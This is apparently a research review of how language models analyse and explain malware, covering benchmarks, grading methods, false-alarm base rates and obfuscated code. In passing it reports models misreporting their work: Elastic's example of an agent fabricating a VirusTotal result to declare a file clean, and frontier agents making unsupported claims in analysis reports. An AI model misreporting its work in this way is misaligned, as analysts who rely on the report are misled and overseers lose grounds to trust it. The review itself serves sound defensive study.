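*Beyond Classification* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, September 2025) tests more of an analyst's work and uses better references. Its benchmark, MalEval, contains 255 malicious Android apps and 25 harmless ones. The references come from security companies' reports on the malware, which the researchers checked by hand.

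The work has four stages. A model first ranks an app's functions by how suspicious they are, then links them to calls that touch sensitive parts of Android. Next, it writes a report that lists the app's behaviours, cites functions as evidence and summarises the app's purpose. Finally, it must clear harmless apps that an earlier detector might have flagged. The model works from its own summaries of the functions, and it writes each summary with knowledge of the functions that call that function or that it calls. GPT-5-mini, which was not one of the seven models tested, graded the reports.

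| Model | Fidelity | Report quality | Evidence supports the claims | Cited functions exist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.88% | 40.69% | 82.24% | 89.28% | 50.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.84% | 49.61% | 87.75% | 90.85% | 50.58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.44% | 41.25% | 84.55% | 90.48% | 45.88% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.97% | 37.12% | 78.09% | 86.63% | 34.25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12.25% | 30.12% | 81.89% | 92.55% | 33.66% |
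| GPT-4o mini | 14.32% | 27.06% | 74.93% | 77.73% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.36% | 16.63% | 61.00% | 69.12% | 27.06% |

The models were weakest at finding the decisive functions. Fidelity, defined as in CAMA, was low. Removing the tenth of functions that a model rated most suspicious lowered the classifier's confidence by only 9 to 17 per cent. This may partly reflect a limit of the measure, since several functions can contain the same clue and some of them may remain after the removal.

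A second experiment gives more evidence of this weakness. When the researchers withheld information about neighbouring functions, fidelity fell by a further 20 to 45 per cent in relative terms, while the models' ability to find functions with sensitive calls changed by less than 3 per cent. A model can recognise a sensitive call by its name, but it needs the surrounding code to judge how much the call matters.

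The models were also better at citing evidence than at explaining what a whole sample did. Most of the functions they cited were real, and most supported the behaviour they were cited for. Yet scores for report quality, which covers the main purpose, completeness and the strength of the evidence, never reached 50 per cent. One app, from the Ztorg family, made money by secretly sending premium-rate text messages and signing its victims up for paid subscriptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly found that it stole private data, showed advertisements, accepted remote commands and abused Android's accessibility features. But it missed the text messages and subscriptions, and concluded that the app was a mixture of adware and spyware.

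Across the dataset, all the models under-reported privilege escalation (gaining more control of a device than the user granted) and deceptive behaviour. Several over-reported text-message abuse and bank theft, which tend to involve recognisable system calls.

The overall score makes the models look better at explaining than they were, because only half of it comes from their reports. The other half comes from verdicts and from naming the malware's category. Claude's overall score was 50.67 per cent, but it scored about 71 per cent on verdicts and categories and only about 30 per cent on reports. Gemini scored about 62 per cent and about 40 per cent, so it was better at explaining, though its overall score was slightly lower. The report score is three scores multiplied together, so high values are hard to reach.

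More information did not always help. When Zheng and colleagues added each app's components, package name and signing certificate, DeepSeek-V3's report quality rose from 41.25 to 44.76 per cent, but Gemini's fell from 49.61 to 39.02 per cent.

### Larger packages

A program's size may affect how well a model explains it, or only whether the model notices the malicious part. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) has results that help separate these possibilities. The study used malicious packages from PyPI, the public repository for Python code. The models read source code, which is much easier than reading decompiled code, and the "large" packages were those over 10 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with most software.

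The method turns a package into a graph, in which the nodes are files, classes and functions and the connections include calls between them. A small neural network, trained only on whole packages labelled malicious or harmless, classifies the graph. The method then identifies the parts of the graph that contribute most to a "malicious" classification. GPT-4o receives only the 20 most influential connections and the code they join, then judges whether the package is malicious and explains why.

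GPT-4o also graded the descriptions for factual alignment, from 1 to 5, against short advisories from the security company Snyk. A model that classified a malicious package as harmless got 0.

| Package size | Alignment, GPT-4o alone | Alignment, guided GPT-4o | Recall, GPT-4o alone | Recall, guided GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 KB | 3.034 | 2.935 | 97.38% | 99.34% |
| 5–10 KB | 2.643 | 2.661 | 98.30% | 97.45% |
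| Over 10 KB | 1.978 | 2.512 | 67.25% | 87.20% |

Guidance helped GPT-4o notice malicious code in large packages far more than it helped GPT-4o explain it. The average alignment score for large packages rises considerably with guidance, but that average counts each missed package as a zero. Dividing alignment by recall gives a rough average for only the packages that a model recognised as malicious. For large packages, this is 2.94 for GPT-4o alone and 2.88 with guidance. Once GPT-4o had noticed the malicious code, it described large packages about as accurately as small ones. Neither set of descriptions was very accurate, since a 3 on the scale means getting the general type of activity right while missing or misrepresenting critical details.

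### How a wrong explanation can score well

All these results depend on a way of grading text. The cheapest is to count the words that an explanation shares with a reference. Suppose the reference is "The program encrypts the user's documents and sends the key to a remote server", which describes something like ransomware. Two answers show the problem:

- "The program encrypts the user's documents and sends the copies to a remote server." This is wrong, and describes theft or an ordinary backup.
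- "It locks people's files and uploads what is needed to unlock them." This is right.

ROUGE-L, one of CAMA's measures, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, then divides its length by the length of the reference. The wrong answer scores 0.93 because it shares 13 of the reference's 14 words, while the right answer scores 0.14 because it shares only "and" and "to".

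Saha, Rani and Shukla (2025) used a wider set of measures in *MaLAware*. They asked five small models to summarise sandbox reports and compared the summaries with 133 descriptions of their own. Three of their 11 measures don't use those descriptions; one measures readability and two measure how varied the vocabulary is. Llama 2 7B wrote the most readable summaries (40.16) but came second to last in similarity of meaning. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest similarity of meaning (0.7568 out of 1), although its summaries shared few two-word phrases with the descriptions (0.0883).

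Similarity of meaning allows for paraphrase, but it is still a poor test of whether a description is accurate. Descriptions of two unrelated malware samples have a lot in common, because both are about files, processes and servers. *LCC-LLM* (2026), a paper on a model trained for malware analysis, reports an extreme case. When the model had to name a sample's family, its answers had an average similarity of 0.655 to the correct ones, but none matched exactly. Exact matching can be too strict, since security companies often use different names for the same family. Even so, a reader who saw only the similarity score could not tell that the model never produced the expected name.

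A second language model can grade an explanation on its meaning rather than its wording, but its grades depend on the material it is given. In Gao and colleagues' study, the judge received the explanation and the reference, but not the package's code. It gave four scores, and only the one for factual alignment used the reference. The others rated how well the explanation identified an attack tactic, how clearly it traced the program's steps and how closely specific code supported its claims.

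A model might therefore claim that a package collects passwords with one named function and sends them out with another, when the package actually gives an attacker remote control of the machine. If the account was orderly and full of function names, it could score 5 on each of the three quality measures and 1 on factual alignment. The judge could not tell that the functions did not exist. GPT-4o alone averaged 3.053 for quality and 2.602 for factual alignment, and the other models also scored lower on factual alignment than on quality.

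Gao and colleagues compared the judge with two security practitioners on 200 explanations. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the practitioners' averages was 0.879 for tracing the program's steps and 0.729 for factual alignment, the lowest of the four criteria. The practitioners agreed with each other about as much on factual alignment, at 0.702. This supports using the judge to rank explanations, but graders can agree on the order and still all score too generously. The judge, GPT-4o, was also scoring its own explanations, a problem Zheng and colleagues avoided by using an outside judge.

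Human graders can be swayed by style too. In *AutoMalDesc* (2025), people compared script summaries written by two versions of a model, without knowing which version wrote which. They chose one version 54 times and the other 53 times, with 9 ties. Their preferences mostly reflected length, detail and structure rather than accuracy.

A grader has to catch reports that classify a malicious app correctly but miss how it works, as in one real example from MalEval. The app downloaded and ran code that exploits a weakness in Android to take full control of the phone. DeepSeek-V3 correctly reported privilege escalation and categorised the app as a rootkit. As evidence, it cited scripts that the app created, a check for full access and a command that makes files open to every user. The command was only preparation, and the report never mentioned the exploit. This answer would get full marks on a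 multiple-choice question about the behaviour or the category. But someone trying to protect other phones would need to know about the exploit, and the report would lead them to look at file permissions instead.

Such mistakes matter because readers may not notice them. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026) describes a study in which security professionals who used generative AI did no better than beginners who worked without it, and had trouble catching the tool's errors.

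### Longer investigations in 2026

Newer tests let models use tools and follow up on what they find. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (March 2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 80.51 per cent on medium-hard malware tasks, such as analysing a binary with tools, while DeepSeek-Reasoner and o3-mini scored below 50 per cent. These figures are far above those on CyberSOCEval, but the tasks and scoring differ too much for the gap to measure progress.

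Agents can make a new kind of convincing error. Elastic Security Labs' *Evaluating LLMs for SOC automation* describes how a model could call a malicious program clean after making up a result from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service it had never consulted. The final text would look the same as an honest report, so Elastic records every tool the model calls and grades its work as well as its answer.

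Frontier agents still made unsupported claims in July 2026. *Malaika* (2026) used the MalEval dataset to compare several of them with a more tightly controlled system, which has separate steps for locating evidence and reviewing claims. The controlled system made substantially fewer unsupported claims and was more precise when it attributed behaviours to the malware.

The most demanding test of explanation so far uses Fast16, sabotage malware older than Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. SentinelLabs, the research arm of a security company, based the test on a real investigation, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*. In each run, the model works through eight stages, and new evidence repeatedly contradicts its earlier conclusions. MalwareTips' *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models* reports that in July 2026,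 GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 analysed individual parts well but stalled before the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages in three separate runs. This is strong evidence that by mid-2026 a model could explain one complicated program and correct its explanation along the way, but one sample is not enough to tell how often it would succeed on others.

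## Can a model tell malicious code from harmless code that does the same things?

A backup program and a piece of ransomware can share the same steps as well as the same capabilities. Both may go through the folders on a disk, read the files, encrypt them and write them back, so a correct explanation of every step would be nearly the same for both.

Those steps are the program's mechanism. Whether the program is malicious also depends on intent, meaning what it is for and whether the person whose machine it runs on wanted it. Efe and Raina (2026), in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, define malicious code for the models they test as code that acts against a system or its users without their knowledge or consent. The code itself contains at most traces of what those users knew or agreed to.

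### What separates a backup from ransomware

| | Backup program | Ransomware | What the code can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The owner chose to run it | The owner did not, or fell for a trick | A settings window or a request for confirmation, but not who started the program or why |
| The key | The owner holds it | The attacker holds it | Where the key comes from and where it goes, but not who controls the server at the other end |
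| The originals | They stay, or the owner can restore them | They disappear, and only the attacker can restore them | Deleting and overwriting, usually quite clearly |
| Concealment | The program normally shows that it is working | The program often hides until it has finished | Attempts to hide, some of which harmless programs also make |

What a program does with the original files is the easiest of these to read from code, but it isn't enough to show that the program is malicious. Someone who encrypts a laptop's disk in case of theft also wants no readable copies left behind.

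Ransomware and legitimate software sometimes use identical encryption code. *RAPPER* (2020), a paper on detecting ransomware from a processor's activity, notes that a ransomware family called Mamba uses disk-encryption software to encrypt its victims' data. RAPPER's detector can identify disk encryption but not whether the user wants it, so it relies on the user to confirm. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports the same limit in detecting AI agents that employees use without permission. Its tests include an agent and a harmless "twin" that run the same script and connect to the network in the same pattern. Only the remote service differs, so a detector that ignores the service's identity can't distinguish them.

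Most ransomware is easier to spot than this, though often because of details other than the encryption itself. The detector in *ranDecepter* (2025) looks for ransom notes and for file extensions that known ransomware uses. It misclassified none of 45 ordinary applications, including the encryption program VeraCrypt and the compression tool 7-Zip. A ransom note states who holds the key, and a language model can read the note if it is stored in the program's file. *Crypto-Ransomware and Their Defenses* (2023) found a less direct clue. During its busiest periods, 7-Zip used three kinds of Windows function, while typical ransomware used six to ten. That difference comes from how people happen to write these programs, and the paper warns that ransomware could evolve to imitate harmless software.

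### Is concealment visible in code?

Attempts to hide might partly reveal a program's intent, because a program that runs with its owner's consent has little reason to hide. How much they reveal depends on what the program is hiding from.

Protection against reverse engineering, like stripping, is weak evidence of malware because software companies use it too. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025), which introduces an agent for malware analysis, gives such protection as an example of behaviour that does not clearly indicate whether a program is malicious or harmless. In *TRIAGE-CPG*'s test set, 33 per cent of the harmless programs and 29 per cent of the malicious ones came inside a packer, a protector or an installer. Treating every such wrapper as a sign of malware would have been wrong slightly more often than right.

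Code that attacks the owner's defences is better evidence of malice. One program that Project Ire examined contains the names of several antivirus processes, searches for them among the running programs and shuts them down. Few legitimate programs need to do that, and a model can find the list of targets in the binary. But Project Ire also read too much into the program. Microsoft reports that it described another function as a defence against debugging, and a separate checking step marked that claim as unsupported.

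Concealment can also be invisible in code. A command in a server program may look like any other and be secret only because the documentation doesn't mention it.

### Verdicts from decompiled code

Experiments differ in how much their harmless programs resemble malware. Efe and Raina wrote 50 harmless utilities for encryption, networking, monitoring and similar jobs, so that a model could not classify a program just by detecting a network connection or a cipher. They compared these with 50 malicious programs, nearly all from known malware families. They compiled all 100 programs and decompiled each with two tools, Ghidra and RetDec.

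Given only one decompiler's output, five inexpensive models had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranging from 61.1 to 88.9 per cent. With both decompilers' outputs, the scores ranged from 78.0 to 92.5 per cent, and four of the five models beat their best single-decompiler result. The models seldom flagged harmless programs as malware. They more often missed malware, in many cases because one decompiler had obscured the relevant code. These results are encouraging, but the harmless programs were small utilities, such as a cipher or a web downloader, which share components with malware but don't perform the same overall tasks. Telling them from malware is probably easier than telling a backup program from ransomware.

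Models mistook harmless programs for malware much more often in Chawla and Prasad (2026), *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*. The researchers told each model to look for suspicious functions and patterns, then answer only true or false. On files from 2017, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 260 of 330 harmless programs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 144 of 308, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 52 of 364.

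Chawla and Prasad then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, meaning they trained it further on examples of one task. They used 100 malicious and 100 harmless programs, choosing the smallest of each to save money and fit the model's input limit. The new test had 120 malware samples from 2025 and 28 harmless drivers and system utilities, which they picked because, like much malware, these work closely with the operating system. XGBoost, in the last row, is a conventional classifier built from decision trees and trained on features of the files.

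| System | Malware caught (of 120) | Harmless cleared (of 28) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 24 | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned | 101 | 22 | 81.4% |
| XGBoost | 106 | 24 | 87.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at catching malware, but no better at clearing harmless programs that resemble it. The tuned model raised two more false alarms, which could easily be chance in a group of 28. Chawla and Prasad conclude that it beat XGBoost, whose accuracy they report as about 74 per cent. But the counts in their table give XGBoost an accuracy of 87.8 per cent, higher than the tuned model's 83.1 per cent.

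### Adding up suspicious capabilities

Choi (2026), in *MARS*, tested whether a program can be judged malicious by listing its capabilities and adding up points for them. The test used six models and 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. Each model saw the same evidence, mainly file headers, the names of outside functions and readable text. In one setup, the model gave a verdict directly. In the other, it listed claims about the program, such as signs of network use or resistance to analysis, and rated the severity of each. A fixed formula then turned the claims into a score, subtracting points for signs of a trustworthy publisher.

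The direct verdicts were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The models apparently used something that the sum left out, such as how the pieces fit together, although a better list or formula might have narrowed the gap. The practical advantage of Choi's formula is that an analyst can change the weights later and recompute every verdict without running the model again.

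A classifier can also reach good verdicts without understanding what a program does. Choi trained a simple one on five facts about each file: the type of processor it was built for, its size, how random its bytes look, whether it is packed and whether it has a digital signature. Its balanced accuracy was 93.6 per cent on Windows files and 88.8 per cent on Linux files, against averages of 92.4 and 90.9 per cent for the models' direct verdicts. In this collection, 88 per cent of the programs for older 32-bit Windows processors were malicious, compared with 14 per cent for the newer 64-bit type, so processor type alone was a strong clue.

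The models probably used more than this. On the 300 files the simple classifier was least certain about, it was right 71 per cent of the time, while the models were right 84 to 94 per cent of the time. But the evidence included product and publisher names, so the models may have done better by recognising familiar products, which wouldn't show that they can work out what an unfamiliar one does.

### Separating mechanism from intent

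*TRIAGE-CPG*, which researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC and Google presented in November 2026, is the most informative test of verdicts from code so far. It gave eight models the same 600 Windows programs, half of them malicious. The programs had about 1,000 functions each on average, far too many for a model to read cheaply, so a formula first chose where to look:

Priority = 0.5 × boundary + 0.25 × caller prominence + 0.25 × length

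"Boundary" is 1 for a function that calls on the operating system or another outside library and sits at the edge of the program's network of internal calls, and 0 otherwise. Caller prominence measures how important the function is as a starting point for calls to others. The model read the top tenth of the functions, but at least 10 (or all of them, in a very small program) and at most 75. It could then follow leads and read up to 30 more before giving a verdict. The best model read about 40 functions per program.

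For every function, the researchers asked the model to describe the mechanism separately from any inference about intent, and to give the strongest harmless explanations. For a function that encrypts a folder, the model would record the encryption and add that the function might belong to a backup tool. At the end, the model labeled the file "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", where "suspicious" meant sending it for deeper analysis. The researchers didn't compare this with a prompt that mixed mechanism and intent, so it is unknown how much the separation helped.

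Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall result. DeepSeek V4 Pro, given the same budget and instructions, behaved very differently.

| Model | Files | Flagged as malicious | Sent for deeper analysis | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 300 malicious | 65.0% | 12.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 300 harmless | 4.0% | 2.3% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 300 malicious | 60.3% | 36.4% | 3.3% |
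| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 300 harmless | 21.0% | 45.7% | 33.3% |

DeepSeek let very little malware through, but it did so by flagging most programs as suspicious, including most of the harmless ones. Gemma 4 26B flagged 88 per cent of malware outright, but its specificity was only 37 per cent. It gave the same verdict as Gemini 3.5 Flash on fewer than half of the files. The choice of model therefore also sets how much suspicion is enough to flag a program.

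Preliminary tests with a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, suggest that suspicious mechanisms are easy to find and that extra context helps mainly by showing when they have an innocent purpose. From the first batch of functions alone, the model caught 90 of 100 malicious programs but wrongly flagged 56 of 100 harmless ones. With added information about the file itself, such as its headers, sections and embedded resources, it wrongly flagged only 30 and missed just one more malicious program. Letting it read more functions had a similar effect. Across nine configurations, the extra reading corrected the verdict on 30 harmless programs and made it wrong on 11, but did not consistently improve detection of malware.

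The models also wrote reports, which an automated judge compared with outside evidence. Agreement was 75 to 96 per cent on the code's capabilities, 66 to 83 per cent on the program's role, and 56 to 76 per cent on the type of malware. It was only 1 to 6 per cent on the malware family, partly because naming a family takes knowledge of the wider attack. On harmless programs, an average of 35 per cent of reports claimed too much. The judge was one of the eight models, so the exact figures are less reliable than the order of the categories.

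The models were less accurate on large programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78 per cent of malware in the smallest fifth of files but only 33 per cent in the largest, and it still rarely flagged harmless programs. Gemma 4 26B kept catching malware in large files, but the share of harmless programs it correctly identified fell from 73 to 17 per cent. Each model seems to default to its usual bias when it can read only a small part of the program.

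Models also had trouble with packers and similar wrappers, both malicious and harmless. These made up 31 per cent of the test set, but on average 44 per cent of the malware that models cleared and 44 per cent of the harmless programs they flagged. They also made up 61 per cent of the malware that models sent for deeper analysis, which is arguably the right decision for a file whose contents are hidden.

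The correct answers came from VirusTotal, which collects results from many antivirus engines. The researchers counted a file as harmless if no engine detected it and as malicious if at least ten did, and left out everything in between. This removes many mistaken labels, but it also removes files with conflicting results, probably including programs of uncertain purpose. A new malicious program that no engine yet recognises would count as harmless, and a model that flagged it would be marked wrong. The labels also don't reflect how a file is used, so a disk-encryption program would count as harmless even when Mamba's operators run it on someone else's computer.

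### Backdoors inside legitimate programs

Malicious code is harder to recognise inside a program that legitimately does similar things. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a benchmark built from such cases. The researchers added small backdoors to open-source server software and compiled it without debugging symbols. An agent with Ghidra and other tools then had to say whether a program contained a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function responsible.

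The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49 per cent of these tasks, although the researchers considered the backdoors fairly obvious to a skilled person. On clean programs, models wrongly reported a problem 28 per cent of the time.

In one success, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that part of a web server could run system commands. It remarked that this might be legitimate, then traced the call and found that the command came from an undocumented field in a visitor's request. The search took less than five minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 found a similar call in dnsmasq, a program that gives out network addresses, but assumed it was part of the program's legitimate feature for running scripts. It never checked the source of the command, which was a message from another computer.

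Both servers ran a system command, but they differed importantly in who supplied it. The code showed this difference, so a model could have found the evidence of intent by tracing the data back to its source. The same approach would help with ransomware, where the path of the encryption key reveals more than the encryption does. The dnsmasq case also shows a danger in asking a model for innocent explanations, as *TRIAGE-CPG* does, because the model may accept one without testing it.

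Some false alarms came from errors about what the code does rather than its intent. Gemini 3 Pro reported that one server would run a command hidden in a numerical setting, but the source code only reads the setting as a number. Like Codex's "backdoor" answer in 2022, Gemini's answer described a plausible attack that had no basis in the code.

Newer results are better on false alarms than on detection. The leaderboard in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* covers 26 models, and the top score is still 49 per cent, shared by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini's false-alarm rate was 17 per cent. A version of GPT-5.2 Codex set to reason at length found 46 per cent of the backdoors and raised no false alarms. The leaderboard dates from February 2026, so it is a poor guide to the strongest models at the end of that year.

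### Project Ire

Microsoft's agent, Project Ire, has had a more realistic trial. It receives a file with no information about its origin, analyzes it with decompilers and other tools, and records the evidence for each claim. A separate step checks the final report against that record.

In August 2025, Microsoft published results from two tests of a system built on language models. The first test used Windows drivers, some from a public list of drivers that attackers use and some from Windows Update. The system caught 83 per cent of the malicious drivers and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the harmless ones, and 98 per cent of the drivers it flagged were malicious. The second test used nearly 4,000 files that none of the company's other automated tools had been able to classify, all created after the underlying models' training ended. The system caught 26 per cent of the malicious files and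 wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the harmless ones, and 89 per cent of the files it flagged were malicious.

The large drop in recall is not surprising, because the easier files had already been removed. An agent that finds a quarter of the malware left over by everything else, and is right about nine times in ten when it flags a file as malware, saves experts some time. Microsoft's project page, *Project Ire*, repeats the driver figures and gives no later ones. It describes the checking step as a way to make the agent prove what it can, mark what is only suspicious, and claim no more than the evidence supports. Microsoft plans to use the agent in its Defender security products under the name Binary Analyzer.

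### When most files are harmless

The earlier calculation of false alarms for Andam and colleagues' classifier follows a general formula, in which p is the share of files that are malicious:

Share of flags that are correct = (recall × p) / (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

In its test, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.96, counting only outright "malicious" verdicts. If 1 file in 100 were malicious, then among 10,000 files the model would flag 65 of the 100 malicious ones and 396 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 65 of its 461 flags, or about 14 per cent, would be correct. The share of malware among the files Gemini sent for deeper analysis would fall to about 5 per cent, from 84 per cent in the balanced test. The verdicts would still be informative, since a flagged file would be 14 times as likely to be malicious as a file picked at random, but they would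 not be good enough to block files automatically.

Applying the formula to Project Ire's precision of 0.89, recall of 0.26 and false-alarm rate of 4 per cent implies that roughly 55 per cent of the hard files were malicious. If 1 file in 100 were malicious, about 6 per cent of the flags would be correct at the same recall and false-alarm rate. This is no reason to avoid using the agent on hard files, but we shouldn't expect the same precision on everything that people download. Grabowski and colleagues think that a practical detector needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001 per cent. A model with no false alarms on BinaryAudit wouldn't have shown that it meets this standard, because we would need to test it on about 300,000 harmless files without a false alarm to be reasonably confident of such a low rate.

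*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to get closer to telling the two apart. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro sandbox reports on 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs. It caught 96.2 per cent of the malware but also flagged 8.8 per cent of the harmless files, including a signed program that changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The researchers had the model write a precise rule for the behaviour it had flagged as suspicious in that program, then ran the rule on 7,006 harmless programs. It matched 158 of them, or 2.3 per cent. Knowing how often harmless software does something is essential to a verdict, and a model can't learn that from reading one program.

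They therefore had Gemini write thousands of rules from known malware and kept only those that matched none of the 7,006 harmless programs. Their full system, Trident, takes a majority vote among these rules, Gemini's own reading of the sandbox report, and a conventional classifier trained on features of the file. The table applies the published rates to 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious. TRIAGE-CPG was tested on a different collection, so its row can't be fairly compared with the others.

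| System | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro reading code (TRIAGE-CPG) | 65 | 396 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro reading sandbox reports | 96 | 871 | 10% |
| Conventional classifier alone | 94 | 10 | 90% |
| Trident | 96 | 3 | 97% |

The conventional classifier doesn't explain how a program works, but it raises far fewer false alarms than Gemini alone. It was trained on thousands of labelled harmless files, whereas Gemini judged each program in isolation. Without retraining, the classifier's performance on new malware dropped considerably after a year. Trident's held steady because new malware often repeats behaviour that the rules already describe.

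## How understanding holds up on compiled, renamed and disguised code

A model that correctly reports that a program encrypts files may have worked this out by following the code, but it may also have relied on a function name such as "encrypt_files" or remembered the program from its training data. An analyst with new malware needs a model that can follow the code, because the file may have no helpful names and there may be no existing description of it.

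Researchers can separate these explanations by removing the names, by using a program that has never been public, or by doing both.

| What the model relies on | Public program, names removed | Private program, names kept | Private program, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the code does | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Names and readable text | Large fall | Little change | Large fall |
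| Memory of the program | Small fall if the structure is still recognisable | Large fall | Large fall |

Replacing the source code with a binary is a less precise test because it removes names and also makes the computation harder to follow. Either change could cause a fall in accuracy. A model can also use every kind of clue at once, as people do. An analyst who recognises a standard cipher, for instance, doesn't work it out from the arithmetic.

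Names clearly mattered to weaker models. Random names made Codex worse at answering open-ended questions in 2022, and more descriptive names seemed to help the small models in CAMA pick out important functions.

### GPT-4 and obfuscated code in 2023

Fang, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, removed the comments from programs in JavaScript, Python and C and asked five models to explain them. Four graduate students judged 97.4 per cent of GPT-4's explanations correct. The code still contained its names, and GPT-4 used them, inferring from a variable called "Benchmark" that some code tested performance. It also used memory, identifying one file as part of Heron, a system developed by Twitter, although the word "Twitter" appeared nowhere in the file. Associations sometimes misled it. It reported that a stock-market script used pandas, a popular data library,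 when the script used only two other libraries that often appear alongside pandas.

The researchers then obfuscated the JavaScript programs in five ways, and GPT-4 explained the results with 87 per cent accuracy. Replacing names with random ones lowered accuracy only a little, so GPT-4 was relying on more than names. The most elaborate method lowered it a lot. The 87 per cent was graded differently from the figure for the original code. People checked the explanations of the original programs, whereas GPT-4 itself judged whether each explanation of an obfuscated program roughly matched the one it had given for the original. Many of the programs were also public, so GPT-4 may have been helped by remembering them from its training.

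Explaining code was much easier than rewriting it. GPT-4 produced readable versions that worked correctly for only 4 of 100 winning entries from a contest for deliberately unreadable C programs, while the older GPT-3.5 did so for 8. GPT-4 recognised that 22 of the entries came from the contest, but it was wrong when it tried to give the year or the programmer. A model can evidently recognise a program from memory without recalling the details.

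In one of the study's malware cases, GPT-4 correctly explained every function but wrongly judged some of them malicious. The malware, KratosKnife, is a set of Python scripts for controlling infected computers. It includes helper functions that encrypt code files with a key supplied to the script and work independently of the malicious parts. When asked whether these helper functions were malicious, GPT-4 said they were, because they encrypted files and replaced the originals. But it had already correctly explained that the encrypted code went into separate files. Whether a program replaces the original files is one of the clearer differences between ransomware and a backup program.

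GPT-4 had the opposite problem with an Android program that stole text messages. It correctly explained the three relevant files out of 908, but found nothing suspicious when it considered the explanations one at a time. It noticed the theft only when the researchers combined all three explanations.

Models did not always recognise even famous malware. Fang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 about 11,000 lines of decompiled code from WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals and large companies in 2017. GPT-3.5 identified several behaviours that analysts had already published, including the creation of a Windows service with an official-sounding name, but it summarised the code only as a complex program that handled files and network traffic.

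### Nine models and the best human analysts

Many later tests use capture-the-flag challenges, typically small programs containing a secret that the solver must recover. *Reveree* (2026) explains that these challenges reduce reverse engineering to a controlled task with an answer researchers can check.

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., 2026) tested nine models on two such programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. One, RPC, is a server with its own protocol, and the other, Secrets, is a file manager that encrypts its files. The models used IDA Pro, a professional decompiler. Like the human participants, they could not run the programs. Each model analysed each program five times and wrote a report each time. A report earned one point for each of seven things the model had understood. GPT-5.1 graded the reports and agreed with the consensus of human annotators on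 94.5 per cent of 200 sampled judgements.

For each program, the researchers ranked the 48 people by points earned per unit of time and used the top ten as their reference group.

| | RPC (out of 7) | Secrets (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
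| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

An ordinary statistical test asks whether two averages differ. If it finds no significant difference, the groups may be equally good, or the samples may simply be too small to tell. Doria and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the model is worse by at least a set margin, here one point:

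D = average model score − average human score

Starting assumption: D ≤ −1

Alternative: D > −1

The test rejects the starting assumption only if the data make it unlikely. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a group. On Secrets, the group averaged 5.07, so D was −0.43. The lower limit for D, which allows for variation between runs and between people, was −0.92, just above −1, so the group passed. On RPC, D was −1.50 and the lower limit was −2.21, so the group failed. Group results can hide large differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on both programs when the researchers tested it alone.

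GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 each passed on both programs. This is good evidence that none of them was more than one point behind the top people, but the test doesn't establish that they were equal or better. The researchers chose a one-point margin because even strong participants sometimes missed a point, but one point is a seventh of everything there was to find.

The three models took about 10.5 minutes on RPC and 11 on Secrets, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for the top people.

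### The same program as source and as decompiled code

To test how much the form of the code mattered, Doria and colleagues first changed the decompiler tool so that it returned a function's original source code, with its real names and types. Across all nine models, the average score rose by 0.80 points on RPC and 0.58 on Secrets.

The three strongest models scored about the same with source code as with decompiled code, but they read less of it. They looked at 65 per cent of the functions in RPC, down from 89 per cent with decompiled code, and 33 per cent of those in Secrets, down from 73 per cent. Names and types apparently let these models read less without changing what they understood. Their scores had little room to improve, though, because they were already close to full marks on RPC.

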